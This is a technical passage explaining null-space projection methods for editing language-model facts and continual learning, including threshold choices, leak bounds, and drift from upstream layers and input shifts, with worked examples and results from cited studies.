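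The strong effect of $\lambda$ follows from AlphaEdit's formula. For one batch of edits, the update's spectral norm can't exceed $\|R\|_2 / (2\sqrt{\lambda})$, whatever the keys are. This limit is half the norm of $R$ when $\lambda = 1$ and 158 times that norm when $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. The leak bound is the product of the update's squared norm, which regularization limits, and the energy in the kept directions, which the projector limits. When the threshold is loose, the projector barely reduces that energy, so nearly all the control comes from $\lambda$.

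Once $\lambda$ is large enough to prevent collapse, its exact value matters much less. Yang and colleagues also report specificity for four values in the stable range:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.25% | 66.36% | 72.76% |
| 0.1 | 74.17% | 66.38% | 72.87% |
| 0.01 | 74.56% | 66.19% | 72.95% |
| 0.001 | 74.95% | 62.55% | 73.08% |

Efficacy was above 99% in every case. Specificity was slightly better with weaker regularization on Llama and Olmo, but on Qwen it fell by almost four points at the lowest $\lambda$. The paper states that the average of the three scores moved by at most 0.81 points over this range. That fits Llama, but Qwen's averages span 1.56 points. So $\lambda$ mostly guards against runaway updates, and raising it further does not reliably protect more neighboring facts.

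### The price of a stricter threshold

Lowering $\tau$ below its default makes the projector remove more. When Yang and colleagues did this, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply.

The keys of new facts resemble the keys of old ones, so the directions that a stricter projector removes also carry part of what the edit needs. In the single-fact formula with $\lambda = 1$, if a stricter threshold reduces $s$, the squared length of the key's kept part, from 9 to 1, the edit closes 50% of the gap instead of 90%. Its norm rises from $0.3\,\|R\|$ to $0.5\,\|R\|$ because the layer has to produce its new output from a weaker signal. The stricter threshold lowers the energy factor in the leak bound but raises the norm factor, which offsets some of the benefit.

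These ablations are a good reason not to credit AlphaEdit's results to its projector. The comparison with MEMIT doesn't isolate the projector either, because AlphaEdit also adds the penalty $\|DP\|^2$, which MEMIT lacks. But we can learn little about a projector that removes thousands of directions from testing one that removes a few dozen. The rise in specificity at lower thresholds is evidence that projection can protect behavior.

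Projectors that remove more can have large effects. In GuardSpace, the projector supplied nearly all the protection. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) reports a smaller but clear effect for DRAPE, a method for training a model on a series of tasks about images. All the tasks share a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. DRAPE projects this network's gradients away from the leading directions that hold 99% of the energy of earlier tasks' inputs.

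On a benchmark of eight tasks, final accuracy averaged 67.48% with the projection and 64.86% without it. When Hu and Zhou removed the projection, accuracy on ImageNet, the third task, dropped from 94.16% to 83.62%, but accuracy on the last two tasks rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points. As in the AlphaEdit experiment, protecting earlier tasks somewhat reduced new learning, but here the loss was much smaller relative to the benefit.

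### Choosing small directions relative to the whole

A threshold can be a fraction of the total energy instead of a fixed number. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, do this in a continual-learning method called NESS. They take the singular values of the matrix of stored inputs, whose squares are the energies along each direction, and keep a direction if

$$\sigma_i \le \varepsilon_1 \|K_0\|_F.$$

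The Frobenius norm $\|K_0\|_F$ is the square root of the total energy, so with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$, a direction counts as free if it holds at most a millionth of that total. Scaling all the activations, or replacing a sum with a mean, doesn't change which directions count as free.

NESS trains on the first task without constraints. For every later task, it puts each layer's kept directions in a fixed matrix $U$ and trains only a second matrix $V$, which starts at zero. The layer's update is the product of the two, so it stays in the approximate null space with any optimizer. The derivation builds $U$ from the inputs of all earlier tasks, but the printed algorithm uses the current task's data. This difference matters in a reimplementation because only the earlier tasks' inputs give the intended protection.

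Pham and colleagues prove that the leak on each stored input is at most $\varepsilon_1 \|K_0\|_F \|V\|_2$. This bound covers the worst case as well as the average, but it weakens as the sample grows because the Frobenius norm grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$ and a million inputs of equal length $\ell$, the bound is $\ell\|V\|_2$, which an unprojected update with the same norm also satisfies. With 1,000 kept directions, the bound on the mean limits the root-mean-square leak to about 3% of $\ell\|V\|_2$, however many inputs there are.

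The size of $V$ still matters in both bounds. Pham and colleagues propose weight decay to control it, but weight decay only pulls $V$ towards zero and sets no upper limit. It made little difference in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, earlier tasks gained 0.03 points on average with weight decay and lost 0.28 without it, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds.

NESS forgot very little on three image benchmarks:

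| Benchmark | NESS: accuracy | NESS: change on earlier tasks | Gradient projection memory: accuracy | Gradient projection memory: change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.46% | +0.03 | 71.63% | −0.28 |
| Five datasets, 5 tasks | 90.20% | −0.58 | 90.61% | −1.17 |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 63.72% | +0.41 | 63.56% | −1.39 |

These are modest improvements on the older method of Saha and colleagues. TRGP, a related method that reuses directions from selected earlier tasks, did better than NESS on two of the benchmarks, reaching 75.21% on CIFAR-100 and 92.78% on the five datasets. Its forgetting was even lower than that of NESS on those two, but higher on MiniImageNet.

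Pham and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon_1$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 and got the best results with 0.001 or 0.0005. High values made training almost unconstrained and led to heavy forgetting, while very low values left too little room to learn new tasks. They describe the choice of $\varepsilon_1$ as an open problem.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

The published rules limit different quantities:

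| Method | A direction counts as free if | Limit on the energy in all free directions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | its eigenvalue is at most 0.01 | 0.01 times the number of free directions (if $C$ is a mean) |
| Adam-NSCL | its singular value is at most 10 or 30 times the smallest | None from the rule itself; below 5% of the total where measured |
| Gradient projection memory | it is outside the leading directions that hold 95% to 100% of the energy | 0% to 5% of the total |
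| DRAPE | it is outside the leading directions that hold 99% of the energy | 1% of the total |
| NESS | it holds at most a millionth of the energy (for $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$) | A millionth of the total times the number of free directions |

Limiting the free directions' share of the energy is the easiest rule to interpret, because it directly limits the sum in the leak bound. But energy is a squared length, so the leak can be a larger percentage than the energy share. If the free directions hold 1% of the energy, the root-mean-square leak can reach 10% of what the same update norm could cause without a projector. If they hold 5%, it can reach 22%.

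None of these rules takes the size of the update into account, so it is better to choose the threshold by the leak that it produces. A convenient measure compares the leak with the layer's normal output:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(DPCPD^\top)}{\operatorname{tr}(WCW^\top)}}.$$

In the two-dimensional example $\rho$ is 0.3, since outputs of size 1 changed by 0.3. Computing it requires only the weights, the update and $C$, so nobody has to run the stored prompts again. A practical procedure is:

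1. Divide the second-moment matrix by the number of stored inputs before decomposing it.
2. For several thresholds, note how many directions are free and what share of the energy they hold.
3. Compute the update for each threshold with the same regularization, and include a run with $P = I$, which switches the projector off.
4. For each run, measure $\rho$, the largest leak on any single stored input, the success of the update and the protected behavior on validation prompts.
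5. Repeat the comparison with another regularization strength, since a smaller update may achieve the same protection with a looser threshold.

How large a $\rho$ is acceptable depends on how the later layers respond to the disturbance, so choosing between the candidates requires behavioral tests. A report of the result should give the number of stored inputs, the normalization of the matrix, the number of free directions and their energy share, the regularization strength, the norm of the final update and both leak measurements. Stating only that $\tau = 0.01$ is not enough, because the projector could remove thirty directions or ten thousand at that threshold.

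## How updates in earlier layers change what later layers receive

The leak calculations so far held each layer's inputs fixed. That is accurate for the first updated layer, but a leak there changes the vectors that later layers receive for the same prompt. This *upstream drift* is a separate source of error, and a test that reuses a layer's recorded inputs can't detect it.

### Two sources of change in one layer

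Suppose a layer received $x$ for some prompt before the update and now receives $x + e$, because earlier layers changed. Its own weights go from $W$ to $W + D$. Its output then changes by

$$(W + D)(x + e) - Wx = \underbrace{Dx}_{\text{leak}} + \underbrace{(W + D)e}_{\text{upstream drift, through the new weights}}.$$

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) uses this split to show that AlphaEdit's projector limits $Dx$ but not the other term, which can be large even if $Dx$ is exactly zero. Even a layer with frozen weights ($D = 0$) changes its output whenever $We$ isn't zero.

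Multiplying out the second term gives $Dx + We + De$. The interaction term $De$ appears only if this layer and an earlier one both changed. The projector makes $De$ small only if $e$ lies mostly in the directions the projector removes, which a layer-by-layer method does not ensure. An earlier layer's projector restricts which inputs its update responds to, but not the directions in which the update changes that layer's output.

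The two-layer network from before shows how much this can matter. It has $W^1 = I$ and $W^2 = (1, 1)$, with the updates $D^1 = \operatorname{diag}(0, 2)$ and $D^2 = (0, 3)$. On the stored input $(1, 0)$, these updates changed nothing. Now let the stored inputs be the pair from the leak example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. With the same threshold of 0.02, the second direction counts as free in both layers, so both updates pass through their projectors unchanged. On the first input, the results are:

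| Updated layers | Vector entering layer 2 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 only | (1, 0.3) | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 only | (1, 0.1) | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Both | (1, 0.3) | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The separate changes add up to 0.5, and the interaction adds the other 0.6. A check of layer 2 on its old inputs would show a change of 0.3, about a quarter of the actual 1.1. On the second input, the output moves by the same amount in the other direction, from 0.9 to −0.2.

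The interaction is large because both updates act on the same direction. Layer 1 now triples the small second coordinate, and layer 2 weights it four times as heavily as before, so the coordinate's contribution to the output becomes 12 times as large.

### From one block to the next

A similar split works for a whole transformer block, including its nonlinear parts. Let $F_l$ be block $l$ before the update and $F'_l$ the same block afterwards. If $x_l$ is its original input and $e_l$ the drift that reaches it, then

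$$e_{l+1} = \underbrace{F'_l(x_l) - F_l(x_l)}_{s_l} + \underbrace{F'_l(x_l + e_l) - F'_l(x_l)}_{p_l}.$$

Here $s_l$ is the change in the block's output that its own update causes on the old input, and $p_l$ is the change in the updated block's output caused by the incoming drift. The input $x_l$ includes the vectors for all the prompt's tokens. The prompt stays the same, so $e_1 = 0$.

Wu turns this recursion into a bound using Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant $L_l$ for the updated block is a factor by which it never stretches the difference between two inputs, so $\|p_l\| \le L_l \|e_l\|$ and therefore

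$$\|e_{l+1}\| \le \|s_l\| + L_l \|e_l\|.$$

Applying this to one block after another gives

$$\|e_2\| \le \|s_1\|, \qquad \|e_3\| \le \|s_2\| + L_2\|s_1\|, \qquad \|e_4\| \le \|s_3\| + L_3\|s_2\| + L_3L_2\|s_1\|,$$

and, for a network with $n$ blocks,

$$\|e_{n+1}\| \le \sum_{l=1}^{n} \Big( \prod_{j=l+1}^{n} L_j \Big) \|s_l\|.$$

The bound adds up the changes that the updates create, each multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. If every $s_l$ is zero, the output can't change, which is the exact whole-network guarantee again.

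In the two-layer example, the bound is close to the actual change. Layer 1 creates a change of length 0.2, and layer 2 creates a change of length 0.3. The new second layer, $(1, 4)$, has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so the bound is $0.3 + 4.12 \times 0.2 \approx 1.12$. The actual change is 1.1.

In a deep model, multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz constants makes the bound too loose to be useful. If thirty blocks follow a change and each has a constant of 1.5, the bound multiplies the change by about 190,000. Even with a constant of 1.1, the factor is 17. Each constant describes the worst case, where the drift arrives in the block's most sensitive direction, and this is unlikely to happen thirty times in a row. The bound also adds the lengths of the changes, so it ignores any cancellation between them.

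The constants only need to hold on the straight line between a block's old and new inputs, which could make them much smaller. But finding that line requires running the prompt through both models and recording the activations, which is enough to measure the drift directly. The bound helps explain where drift comes from, but it can't certify that a deep model kept its behavior.

### Drift through frozen layers

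Wu also measured drift in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large language model with 48 layers. The model reads from a table of learned vectors at its second layer, and each run of two or three tokens determines which rows it reads. Wu trained the model on seven tasks in sequence, each involving inflecting words in a different language, such as Navajo or Albanian.

One version of the training changed only rows of the table. The other two used LoRA adapters throughout the network, either a single adapter shared by all tasks or a new one for each task that was then added to the weights. Wu compared the vectors at the last prompt token before and after training, using math and programming problems that were not part of any task. The following figures, for the math problems, give the root-mean-square change as a percentage of the original vectors' root-mean-square length:

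| Output of layer | Table only | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 12.76% | 9.09% |
| 12 | 4.25% | 39.50% | 19.02% |
| 24 | 8.62% | 56.58% | 34.40% |
| 36 | 34.52% | 139.45% | 84.60% |
| 48 | 36.39% | 99.73% | 81.09% |

The table-only results are the most informative here because the only new change entered at the second layer and all the later layers were frozen. Relative drift still grew from about 4% at layer 12 to 36% at layer 48. In the last layer's MLP, the input had drifted by 22.2% and the output by 74.5%. So freezing the later layers doesn't stop drift from growing in them. Layers can also reduce drift, as they did between layers 36 and 48 in the shared-LoRA results.

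None of these updates used a null-space projector, and the results come from one training run per method. The results show that drift can pass from layer to layer and grow, but they don't measure how much drift a projected update would cause.

The size of the drift was also a poor predictor of performance. The original model solved 71 of 128 math problems. It solved 68 after table-only training and 32 with shared LoRA. With merged LoRA it solved 94, even though it drifted far more than it did after table-only training. Many of these differences coincided with changes in how often the model gave a final answer that the grading program could read.

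Wu compared how much each method forgot each earlier task with the drift on that task's own inputs since the model had learned it. Across 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation was 0.85. Drift on the general math and programming prompts did not predict which method forgot least. Drift is therefore a better warning sign when it is measured on the protected prompts themselves.

### How editors spread an edit over layers

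MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several layers in order to write one fact. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, describe MEMIT's procedure as follows:

1. Use gradient descent to find a vector at the last edited layer that makes the model produce the new answer. This vector is the target.
2. Run the new facts' prompts through the model in its current state. Record the keys at the next layer to edit and the current vector at the last edited layer.
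3. Divide the remaining gap between the current vector and the target by the number of layers still to edit. Solve for an update that closes this share of the gap.
4. Apply the update and return to step 2 for the next layer.

With five layers, the first has to close a fifth of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last has to close all that is left. If every layer closed its full share and the changes reached the last layer intact, each layer would close a fifth of the original gap.

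This procedure does take upstream drift into account, but only for the facts that it is writing. AlphaEdit treats its different kinds of activations differently:

| Activations | Role in the AlphaEdit formula | Time of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Keys of the new facts | $K_1$ | Again before each layer's update |
| Remaining gap to the target | $R$ | Again before each layer's update |
| History keys | $K_p$ | When the editor writes those facts, then kept in a running sum |
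| Stored inputs | $P$ | Once, in the original model |

The evidence for the first two rows comes from researchers who ran AlphaEdit on several layers. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, explain that edits to lower layers shift the hidden states the editor uses to compute keys at higher layers. Chen and colleagues describe recalculating the remaining gap before each layer's update. The last row follows from Fang and colleagues' statement that they compute $P$ once and reuse it.

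Implementations can differ, so anyone who reuses AlphaEdit's code should check whether the function that computes the keys runs inside the loop over layers, whether anything in that loop rebuilds $P$, and whether the code adds a batch's keys to the history before or after applying that batch's updates. If it adds them before, the history is already slightly out of date when the batch ends.

The stored inputs and history keys become outdated as editing continues. After 2,000 edits to layers 4 to 7 of Llama 3, the same prompts can produce different inputs at layer 8, including in directions in which the projector allows updates.

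### Recording once or recording again

In the two-layer example, recording the inputs again after the first update would have prevented most of the damage. After that update, layer 2 receives $(1, 0.3)$ and $(1, -0.3)$, whose mean energy in the second direction is 0.09. This exceeds the threshold of 0.02, so the new projector blocks $D^2$. The output on the first input becomes 1.3 instead of 2.2.

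The reason is clearer if we group the terms the other way:

$$(W + D)(x + e) - Wx = We + D(x + e).$$

A projector built from fresh recordings limits $D(x + e)$, which includes both the leak and the interaction. It doesn't remove $We$, the drift that the earlier layers already caused. In the example, $We$ is the remaining 0.2.

With fresh recordings, the projector preserves the layer's outputs on the drifted inputs, so the output in the example stays at 1.3 rather than the original 1.1. If the inputs are recorded again after every update, small changes can add up without any single projector failing. Saving the original model's outputs and comparing the final model's outputs with them is therefore useful.

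The cost depends on how often one records. Take 2,000 edits in 20 batches, with five edited layers:

| Recording of the stored inputs | Runs through the stored prompts | Changes missing from the record when a layer is updated |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first edit | 1 | All edits so far to earlier layers |
| Before each batch | 20 | The current batch's edits to earlier layers |
| Before each layer's update | 100 | None |

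Every new recording also requires a new eigenvector computation for each affected layer, on a matrix with 14,336 rows for Llama 3 8B. A compromise that takes less compute is to run a few hundred stored prompts through the original and the current model after each batch. These runs give $x$ and $x + e$ for each edited layer, so one can calculate $Dx$, $We$ and $De$ separately. If $De$ is large compared with $Dx$, the old recordings no longer describe what the layer's update does, and the projector needs to be rebuilt.

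Continual learning has fewer options for recording a layer's old inputs again after earlier layers change. Gradient training changes all the layers at every step, so there is no natural point between one layer's update and the next to do this. A method that has discarded the old data, as Adam-NSCL is designed to do, can't record those inputs again.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, deliberately record only once, though for the edited facts rather than the protected ones. Their aim is for edits that arrive one at a time to produce the same weights as a single batch containing all of them. They take each fact's key $k_i$ and gap $r_i$ from the original model. In the AlphaEdit version of their method, the weights after $t$ edits are

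$$W_t = W_0 + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^\top\Big) P \,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top P + \mu I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the weight on the penalty that keeps the update small. The formula depends only on two running sums. Since the recorded $k_i$ and $r_i$ never change, it makes no difference whether the facts arrive together or separately.

The equivalence holds for edits to a single layer, or to several layers that each have an independent objective. It doesn't hold when MEMIT spreads an edit across layers, because an update to layer 4 changes the keys and gaps at layer 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit but say their method still performs well in such cases and can do better than batch editing.

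With independent objectives, the weights match the batch solution, but the later layers of the edited model still receive inputs that differ from the recorded keys. Most edits still worked when Liu and colleagues applied the MEMIT version of their method to layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3 8B and made 10,000 Counterfact edits one at a time. The final success rate was 91.3%, the same as for batch editing. Matching the batch result required recomputing the weights from the two sums each time. A version that updated the inverse and the weights step by step accumulated rounding errors and ended at 81.2%.

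So somewhat outdated keys can still be good enough for writing facts. This is only indirect evidence about protection, because the success rate comes from prompts about the edited facts, and a batch solution can itself change the answers to protected prompts.

### What outdated keys do to merged edits

Sugawara and Okada measured how outdated keys affect AlphaEdit's updates while studying how several organizations, such as hospitals, could combine their edits in one model without sharing the underlying requests. Each organization, or client, runs AlphaEdit on its own facts and sends the resulting update to a server.

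CollabEdit, an existing merging rule, breaks the null-space constraint because it multiplies each client's update on the right by a weighting matrix, which comes after the projector. Sugawara and Okada tried it on GPT-2 XL with ten clients making 500 Counterfact edits each. The part of the merged update outside the null space had 14% of the update's norm, and edit success was 79.69%, compared with 97.08% when one editor handled all 5,000 facts.

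Their own method, FedAlphaEdit, has each client $i$ also send the projected second-moment matrix of its keys, $PA_iP$. The server then computes

$$\Delta = \Big[\sum_i \Delta_i (PA_iP + \beta I)\Big]\Big(\sum_i PA_iP + \beta I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the client's update and $\beta$ the weight on AlphaEdit's penalty. Multiplying $\Delta_i$ by the matrix next to it cancels the inverse in the client's own AlphaEdit formula. The server can then apply a single inverse for all the clients, and the result is exactly the update that one central editor would have computed.

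The proof assumes that all the keys come from the same model. This is true if the clients edit only one layer. If they edit layers 13 to 17, each client computes its layer 14 keys after making its own 500 edits to layer 13, while the central editor computes them after all 5,000. The keys differ, so the exact equality no longer holds.

When Sugawara and Okada edited five layers, the merged update differed from the central one by an average of 0.4547 across layers, measured as the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the central update. This relative difference grew from layer 13 to layer 17. When they edited only layer 17, it was 0.0176. The shortfall in edit success fell from 2.41 percentage points with five layers to at most 0.10 with one.

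These figures compare two weight updates, so 0.4547 doesn't measure how far activations drifted. The drop to 0.0176 may also overstate the effect of having several layers. In the one-layer comparison, both sides used the same context templates (short texts placed before the prompts) and the same saved targets. Sugawara and Okada report elsewhere that templates generated without a fixed random seed can change the matrix inside the inverse by 9% to 12% from one run to the next. If the five-layer runs used different templates, some of the 0.4547 comes from the templates. Still, the increase from layer to layer is consistent with upstream drift.

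Sugawara and Okada conclude that the error weakens edits but leaves preserved knowledge untouched, because in their decomposition the whole error lies inside the null space. But the error would lie there regardless of what happened to the keys. The merged and central updates both end in $P$, so their difference $E$ does too, and $E = EP$.

For the same reason, a test on the original stored inputs can't detect the problem. It would calculate $EK_0 = EPK_0$, which is close to zero because $PK_0$ is. In the edited model, the stored prompts produce $K_0 + H$ at the later layers instead of $K_0$, so the error changes the output by $EP(K_0 + H)$, and $PH$ can be large. In the two-layer example, $D^2$ also lies within the approximate null space of its layer, yet the leak and the interaction, which both depend on it, account for 0.9 of the total change of 1.1.

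The behavioral tests are better evidence than the decomposition result because, as Sugawara and Okada acknowledge, the projector guarantees that result by construction. They rely on specificity and general benchmarks to show preservation. FedAlphaEdit's specificity was 66.38%, slightly above the central editor's 64.43%, and the two had almost the same average score on six language tasks, 0.3732 and 0.3728. Merging therefore did no visible extra harm. With 2,000 edits on ZsRE, both methods reached 89.40% accuracy on the edited facts, so merging didn't weaken the edits either.

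We can't tell from these comparisons whether upstream drift harms protected knowledge, because the central editor also changes five layers with a projector from the original model. Specificity in this study is the share of related prompts on which the model keeps its old answer, so an unedited model scores 100%. Both editors changed about a third of those answers. Some of that loss could come from upstream drift, and removing one layer's update at a time would help test this.

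### Edits that arrive incomplete

Upstream drift also affects the new facts. A change written at layer 4 has to pass through the next four layers before it reaches the target at layer 8. Chen and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B with Counterfact and found that about 33% of the original gap to the target remained after the editor had updated all five layers.

Chen and colleagues identify two reasons why an earlier layer's update doesn't fully produce the intended change at later layers. First, the update closes only part of the gap assigned to that layer, about half in their measurements, because the formula also has to keep the update small and protect other inputs. Second, later layers change the direction of what the earlier layer wrote. Chen and colleagues compare their measurements with a guide curve on which the cosine between the original and arriving directions is multiplied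 by 0.73 at each layer. At that rate, a change from layer 4 would reach layer 8 with a cosine of about 0.28.

A rough calculation suggests that the local cause matters more. Suppose each layer closes exactly half of its share and nothing gets lost on the way. The fraction of the gap that remains after five layers is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{0.5}{5}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.5}{4}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.5}{3}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.5}{2}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.5}{1}\right) \approx 0.25.$$

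Incomplete local updates alone would thus leave 25% of the gap, compared with the 33% that Chen and colleagues observed. Repeatedly recomputing the remaining gap corrects much of the error that arises between layers, but it can't correct the last layer's shortfall because no layer follows it. The experiment doesn't isolate the interaction between layers, so this breakdown is only approximate.

Scaling up the updates to close the gap made edits succeed more often but reduced specificity, and the combined score was highest when all updates were multiplied by 0.9. This suggests that an edit can succeed well before the vector reaches its target.

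DOW-KE, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, does away with the intermediate target. It optimizes the updates of all the edited layers together, using the probability of the new answer at the end of the network as the objective. Every optimization step runs the model with all the current updates in place, so the gradient reflects how they combine. The update at layer $l$ has the form

$$D^l = P^l_{\text{out}} A^l B^l.$$

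Here $B^l$ is a fixed matrix built from the new facts' keys and an input-side projector, and the optimizer adjusts $A^l$. The extra projector $P^l_{\text{out}}$ keeps the update from changing the layer's output along the main directions its outputs take on unrelated text.

On Llama 3, after 2,000 Counterfact edits, DOW-KE's specificity was about 11 points higher than AlphaEdit's, and its efficacy was slightly higher too. But much of this gain probably comes from a stricter projector. DOW-KE protects the leading input directions up to a set share of the energy, rather than using AlphaEdit's fixed threshold. An ablation separates the two changes:

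| Method on Llama 3 | Works on reworded prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, default threshold | 94.22% | 67.88% |
| AlphaEdit, energy threshold | 90.05% | 77.59% |
| Joint optimization, updates scaled by 1.2 | 95.58% | 77.85% |
| Full DOW-KE | 96.64% | 78.86% |

Changing only the threshold raised AlphaEdit's specificity by almost ten points but lowered its score on reworded prompts by four points. Joint optimization recovered that loss and a little more, with the same specificity. Here, joint optimization mainly helps an edit work well despite a stricter projector.

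The projector is still loose by the standards of continual learning. The full method's scores fit a setting that protects 60% of the energy, which leaves 40% in the free directions. For a given update norm, the root-mean-square leak could then reach 63% of its maximum without a projector. In an ablation, protecting 70% raised specificity to 84.63% but slightly reduced performance on reworded prompts.

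The output-side projector also helped, raising specificity from 74.62% to 76.98% when the input-side projector protected half the energy, but it doesn't rule out harmful interactions. In the two-layer example, layer 1's original outputs have almost no component in the second direction, so an output-side projector would let $D^1$ write changes there, which $D^2$ then amplifies.

Joint optimization accounts for upstream drift only on prompts in the objective. In DOW-KE, these are the prompts for the new facts and a short prompt about each subject, on which a penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions. The broader stored data affects the optimization only through fixed projectors, so the objective does not measure whether edits to layers 4 to 7 change what layer 8 receives on an unrelated protected prompt.

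## New inputs, activation functions and normalization

A model's answers can change even if the projector is exact at every layer, because people rarely type a stored prompt word for word. When they reword it or ask about a neighboring subject, each layer receives a vector that is close to a stored one but not equal to it. The error from this *input shift* depends on how steeply the updated network's output changes with its input, which the null-space condition doesn't limit.

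### Same value, different slope

Suppose a layer's stored input is $x$ and the prompt in use produces $x + e$. If $DPx = 0$, the update changes the layer's output for the new prompt by

$$(W + DP)(x + e) - W(x + e) = DPe.$$

An exact projector removes the part of $e$ that lies in the span of the stored inputs, so the update doesn't change this layer's response to a shift from one stored input towards another. The rest of the shift passes through the projector, and its effect grows in proportion to the update. The projector therefore preserves the layer's output at the stored inputs but not its slope in the free directions. In the two-layer example, the output at the stored input $(1, 0)$ didn't change, but the slope along the second coordinate rose from 1 to 12.

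With AlphaEdit, the shifts that matter most are those that resemble the new fact. For a single edit with key $k$ and no earlier edits, its formula gives

$$DPe = \frac{k^\top P e}{\|Pk\|^2 + \lambda}\,R,$$

where $R$ is again the gap that the edit tries to close. If the free part of $e$ equals a quarter of $Pk$, the prompt receives a quarter of the change that the edited fact receives. Questions about close neighbors of an edited subject plausibly overlap with its key in this way. That would help explain why specificity on Counterfact fell so much further than scores on broad benchmarks. The overlap $k^\top P e$ is cheap to compute for a set of validation prompts before anyone applies the edit.

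### A ReLU unit near its switching point

With activation functions, a small input shift can move a layer's output in a direction that no stored prompt used. Consider a network whose first layer has two ReLU units. For an input $(a, b)$, their pre-activations are $a$ and $b - 0.05a$. On the stored input $(1, 0)$, the second pre-activation is $-0.05$, so that unit outputs zero. The next layer receives $(1, 0)$, and the second direction counts as free. An update then raises the next layer's weight on that direction by 20.

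| Input | Pre-activation of the second unit | Its output | Change in the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stored | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.04) | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The null space is exact here and the first layer never changed, so neither a leak nor upstream drift caused the failure. Tests on mild variations such as $(1, 0.04)$ would show perfect preservation.

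Calculating slopes at the stored input would also miss the problem. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, approximate how a corrupted image changes each layer's output. If $e^l$ is the shift that enters layer $l$, then

$$e^{l+1} \approx J_\sigma W^l e^l,$$

where $J_\sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the activation function at the uncorrupted input. For ReLU these slopes are 1 for active units and 0 for silent ones, so the formula predicts that the second unit stays silent for any shift. Trinh and colleagues point out that ReLU can weaken a shift on its way through the network, and the unit does stop the shift of 0.04. But once a shift is large enough to activate the unit, the new weight amplifies it.

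Recording more prompts helps only if the threshold is low enough. If half the stored inputs were $(1, 0.1)$, the second direction would have a mean energy of 0.00125. This is below AlphaEdit's default threshold of 0.01, so the projector would still allow the update.

In a plain ReLU chain, protection extends to some new inputs. If several stored inputs activate exactly the same units, any weighted average of them also activates those units, and the original network is linear across the region between them. Each layer then receives the same weighted average of its stored vectors, on which an exact update has no effect. This has limited practical use, because two different prompts will rarely activate exactly the same units in a wide network.

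### Gated MLPs

Many current language models use gated MLPs, in which the input to the down-projection is a product of two terms. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes this design for Google's Gemma 3. If $z$ is the normalized vector that enters the MLP, the down-projection receives

$$k = g \odot u, \qquad g = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,z), \quad u = W_{\text{up}}\,z,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Gemma 2 uses the activation function GELU for the gate, while Llama and Qwen use SiLU, but *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that the product has the same structure in both designs.

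These functions are smooth, so unlike ReLU they do not output exactly zero over a whole range of inputs. For example, SiLU maps $-5$ to about $-0.03$. If $u$ is 1, the unit's energy is about 0.001, which is below AlphaEdit's default threshold, so AlphaEdit treats the unit's direction as free.

If a shift changes the gate by $\delta g$ and the other factor by $\delta u$, the product changes by

$$u\,\delta g + g\,\delta u + \delta g\,\delta u.$$

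Two units can both output zero on a stored prompt but respond very differently to a new one. Suppose a shift raises both factors, $g$ and $u$, by 0.1. The output of a unit with $g = 2$ and $u = 0$ rises from 0 to 0.21, while that of a unit with $g = u = 0$ rises only to 0.01. If an update has raised the next weight by 20, it changes the output on the new prompt by 4.2 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second. A projector built from the stored activations can't distinguish the two units because those activations are identical. Their slopes with respect to $u$ at the stored prompt do differ, at 2 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

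### Protecting the slope too

Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, add slope protection to a null-space method for image classifiers. They want to preserve resistance to adversarial attacks, which are barely visible changes to an image meant to make the network misclassify it. Some defenses make a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, but training on new tasks quickly erases this robustness.

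Their method, double gradient projection (DGP), builds on gradient projection memory. For a stored image, let $x^l$ be the input to layer $l$, and let $J^l$ be the matrix of derivatives of $x^l$ with respect to the pixels. DGP aims for

$$D^l x^l = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D^l J^l = 0$$

at every layer. The condition on $x^l$ keeps the layer's output the same, so the activation function operates at the same point and has the same slope there. The condition on $J^l$ means that $(W^l + D^l)J^l = W^lJ^l$. Together they leave $J^{l+1}$ unchanged, and by induction the whole network's output keeps both its value and its derivative at the stored image.

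After each task, DGP adds the leading directions of the derivatives to the memory, along with those of the layer inputs.

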